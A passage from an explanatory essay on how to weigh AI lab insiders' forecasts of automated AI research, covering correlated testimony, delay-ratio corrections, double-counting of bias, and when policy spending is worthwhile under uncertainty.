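Agreement among five people at rival labs should count for more. If their correlation is 0.3, their statements count as about 2.3 independent ones and raise the probability to 52 percent. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, suggests that ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.26 to 0.44.

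Rivals are still far from independent. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff and raise money from investors who want the same story. They also cite one another, as when Clark mentions OpenAI's plan for an automated research intern as one reason to expect progress. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, in which case agreement within it proves little. Agreement is most useful between labs with opposite interests at the time, such as one that supports a rule and one that opposes it.

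The formula is a rule of thumb. It was built for averaging numerical estimates, while most insiders' statements are closer to "yes" or "soon", and nobody has measured the correlation between AI executives. A single correlation also doesn't show why people agree. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources who use the same evidence, confer with each other or share a background. All three can produce the same correlation but call for different corrections.

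In their example, two friends predict a storm. The first raises the listener's probability from 50 percent to 68. The second raises it to 82 percent if the friends saw different weather forecasts, but only to 76 if they saw the same one. In that case, the second friend still helps by making the listener more certain of what the forecast said. But the forecast is right only 80 percent of the time, so no number of friends repeating it could raise the probability above 80 percent. Likewise, five employees describing one internal experiment can establish its result without making that result a more reliable basis for predictions about 2028.

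Goldman may discount followers too heavily. *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that opinions can add weight even when they aren't independent. One reason to take this seriously is that followers choose whom to follow. If researchers with offers from several labs choose the one whose predictions they find most convincing, that choice reflects some judgment of their own, even if they later repeat whatever the lab's leaders say. Goldman's arithmetic holds for people who would follow a mistaken leader just as readily. It is unclear how many lab employees are like that, so a correlation of 0.8 is safer than 1.

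### Correcting a date

Suppose the first executive had instead said at the end of 2025 that AI research would be automated in 24 months. Lab leaders' record on short forecasts suggests delay ratios between 1 and 3, so we might give ratios of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 a 25 percent chance each.

| Delay ratio | Actual wait | Arrives by the end of | Total chance by then | After a 20% chance that it never comes |
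|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 2027 | 25% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 36 months | 2028 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 48 months | 2029 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 72 months | 2031 | 100% | 80% |

The chance of arrival within 36 months, by the end of 2028, is therefore 50 percent if the event comes at all. A delay ratio cannot represent an event that never comes, because current methods fail or governments stop the work, so the reader has to allow for that separately. With a 20 percent chance of "never", the probability of arrival by the end of 2028 is 80 percent of 50 percent, or 40 percent. This is close to the first method's 39 percent only because of the inputs chosen.

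Todd's range of ratios may be too narrow for a forecast this long, and small changes to the list change the answer noticeably. Adding a fifth equally likely ratio of 4 lowers the probability to 32 percent. Adding 0.75 instead, to allow for an event that comes early, raises it to 48 percent.

Using only a few ratios also makes the probability jump, from 20 percent at 35 months to 40 percent at 36. A smooth curve is more realistic. A lognormal curve, which treats halving and doubling the wait as equally large errors, gives about 29 percent when matched to the average and spread of the four ratios on a logarithmic scale. A reader who gets 40 percent from the table should therefore report something like "30 to 40 percent".

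The probability also depends on the date of the forecast. If the executive said "24 months" at the end of 2026, automated research would arrive by the end of 2028 only with a ratio of 1, which has a probability of 20 percent. The passage of time changes the estimate too. If the original forecast's date, the end of 2027, passes without the event, a ratio of 1 is no longer possible. The three remaining ratios and "never" then rise from 20 to 25 percent each, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 drops from 40 to 25 percent.

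Correcting the date works best when the speaker named one, defined the event and has a scored record on similar forecasts over similar periods. Likelihood ratios suit everything else, including vague remarks, admissions, silence and statements in share-offering documents. They can also combine several speakers if the reader allows for correlation. But they depend on two probabilities that nobody can observe directly, so a reader with a good record of delays should usually rely on that record instead. If the methods give very different answers for the same speaker, the reader should find out which input causes the difference before averaging them.

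### Mistakes in discounting

Readers who know about incentives can easily discount for the same bias twice. If the lab had not needed money, the first executive might have made the prediction in only 30 percent of cases where it was false. Raising that to 60 percent already accounts for the fundraising and lowers the answer from 56 percent to 39. Subtracting a few more points for hype would count the fundraising twice. The same mistake is possible with delay ratios, because ratios based on public forecasts already include shading as well as honest error. A reader who doubles a 24-month forecast to 48 and then adds a year because the speaker owns shares has probably overcorrected.

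An incentive to make a statement also doesn't prove the statement false. It usually moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1, and at exactly 1 the statement provides no evidence, so the reader stays at 30 percent. To go below 30 percent, the reader would have to believe that the executive is more likely to make the prediction when it is wrong than when it is right. That can happen, for instance if a lab makes its boldest promises when its research is failing, but the reader would need separate evidence for it. Guerrero, a philosopher who writes about experts with interests of their own, points out that lacking a good reason to trust someone is different from having a good reason to distrust them.

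Medical research shows why the distinction matters. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofits, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Anyone who ignored the funding would think too well of the drugs. But most of the nonprofit-funded studies did not reach unfavorable conclusions either, so a doctor who assumed that every drug praised by its maker was useless would often be wrong.

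Many readers adjust only the forecasts they dislike. Suppose a lab's chief executive says automated research will arrive by 2028, and the founder of a start-up betting against language models says it won't. Before any adjustment, each statement has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the speaker's claim. Adjusting for each speaker's commercial interest reduces both ratios to 1.5, so the statements cancel out and a reader who started at 30 percent stays there. If the reader discounts only the chief executive, the probability falls to 18 percent.

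In a comment on Clarke's post, Geoffrey Miller describes a more extreme version that he calls anti-deference, in which people who worry about AI hear a skeptic such as Gary Marcus and become even more convinced that AGI is near. The remedy is to check both sides' records. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* sets out to check the record of one widely cited AI skeptic, and its author had earlier scored well-known futurists and found them generally wrong.

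Readers can also easily count an insider's claim again when an outsider repeats it. Clark published his forecast in May 2026, and Axios reported it the same week. A reader who gave each a ratio of 1.5 would reach 49 percent from one man's opinion. Axios also changed Clark's wording, from a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" to a model actually training its successor, which requires someone to let it do so.

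The repetition is harder to notice in conversation. Clarke suspects that most people who quote a timeline have not worked one out themselves, and that nearly everything said about timelines comes from perhaps ten forecasters. Another commenter on the post, Evan Gaensbauer, recalls more than a dozen people telling him in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain ability. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them so. He followed up with a couple of them, who said the claim came from Hassabis. Hassabis was right about a year later, but the dozen people had added nothing to his forecast.

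The work of outside experts overlaps too. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, both contributed to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on automated AI research. Someone who treats Greenblatt's forecast, AI 2027 and the workshop report as three separate opinions is partly counting Greenblatt and Larsen twice.

No formula can correct for overlap between insiders' sources after the fact. Pilditch and colleagues show that when a third person combines two reports and passes on only a conclusion, the listener cannot tell how much weight to give that conclusion without knowing how the person allowed for the overlap. It is more practical to ask everyone who gives a date where they got it, and to count each original source once.

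### How far to defer

Someone who ignored lab staff entirely would stay at 30 percent, and someone who adopted Clark's view would move to at least 60. The argument over deference is about which probability between these two to choose.

Those who favor deferring point out that insiders see unreleased models and failed experiments, which outsiders cannot reconstruct by reasoning. Goldman adds that a layperson can have good reasons to believe an expert without understanding the expert's own reasons, as a patient can with a surgeon. Recent evidence supports deferring. METR found good evidence inside Anthropic for an acceleration that outsiders had known about mainly from the company's own statements, and in Todd's comparison, lab leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of most other groups.

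The opposing view is that readers should judge only the arguments and ignore who is making them. A lab that needs money will predict rapid progress in almost any circumstances, so its prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the lab has good reasons, it can publish them. Clark's essay does this, and includes evidence that counts against his own view. He says that AI cannot yet come up with radical new ideas, and that in spring 2026 AI systems improved small language models only about half as much as human researchers had. A reader can weigh this evidence without considering who wrote it. Widespread deference also makes everyone's forecasts worse, because people who adopt each other's numbers stop contributing information.

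Judging only the arguments still requires some trust in the speaker. Clarke's commenters note that somebody selects which arguments reach the public, and that the person making an argument may leave out the counterarguments. People who think they are responding to technical reasons are often just trusting whoever gave them. Outsiders also can't check some of the most important arguments, such as those in the redacted parts of METR's report. Goldman suggests watching whether each side answers the other's objections, but he admits that a polished debater can look better informed than a real expert.

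A middle course is to keep two estimates, one based only on arguments and evidence the reader has examined and another that also takes into account what insiders believe. In the running example, these might be 30 and 41 percent, or 30 and 52 percent if people at several labs agree. The second estimate is the one to act on, but a reader who is asked for an independent opinion can give the first so that insiders' views aren't counted again.

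How far apart the two should be depends on the speaker's record. Goldman thinks past performance may be a layperson's best evidence of which experts to trust, since a claim that only experts can assess today may be obvious to everyone later. For example, anyone in Santa Fe in 2130 will be able to check a forecast of a solar eclipse there that year. By that standard, insiders have earned more trust when they forecast next year's progress in coding and mathematics than when they forecast the full automation of research.

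Williams, a moderate skeptic, argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but thinks it would be wrong to dismiss lab leaders completely, since they have built an enormous industry on technology that works. Much of his disagreement with them is about the starting probability. Someone who starts at 5 percent reaches only 21 percent even after the admission to lawmakers, so convincing that person that insiders are honest would not be enough to change their mind.

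### Planning before the dispute ends

Many decisions do not depend on which of these readers is right. Suppose a government could spend $2 billion on outside auditors and better security at the labs, and this would prevent $20 billion of damage if AI research is automated by the end of 2028. Ignoring any other benefits, the spending is worthwhile if the probability is above:

2 / 20 = 10 percent

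Readers should support it whether they ignore insiders and estimate 30 percent, believe the admission to lawmakers and estimate 68 percent, or correct a more recent forecast and get only 20 percent. The auditors can start work before these readers agree about executives' motives.

Disagreement over the probability could matter for a more expensive measure. If a long halt in development cost $500 billion and prevented $1 trillion of damage, it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 50 percent. The government should hold off at 39 percent and go ahead at 68 percent. Better estimates are worth paying for when reasonable people's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

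If training auditors and securing a lab takes 18 months, a government that waits until mid-2028 for proof will not be ready by the end of that year. Williams, despite his doubts, thinks the possibility that the believers are right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

A government can avoid rewarding exaggeration by responding to forecasts of short timelines with audits and security rules, which burden the labs, instead of subsidies and cheap electricity. Audits also give readers better evidence for their next estimate.
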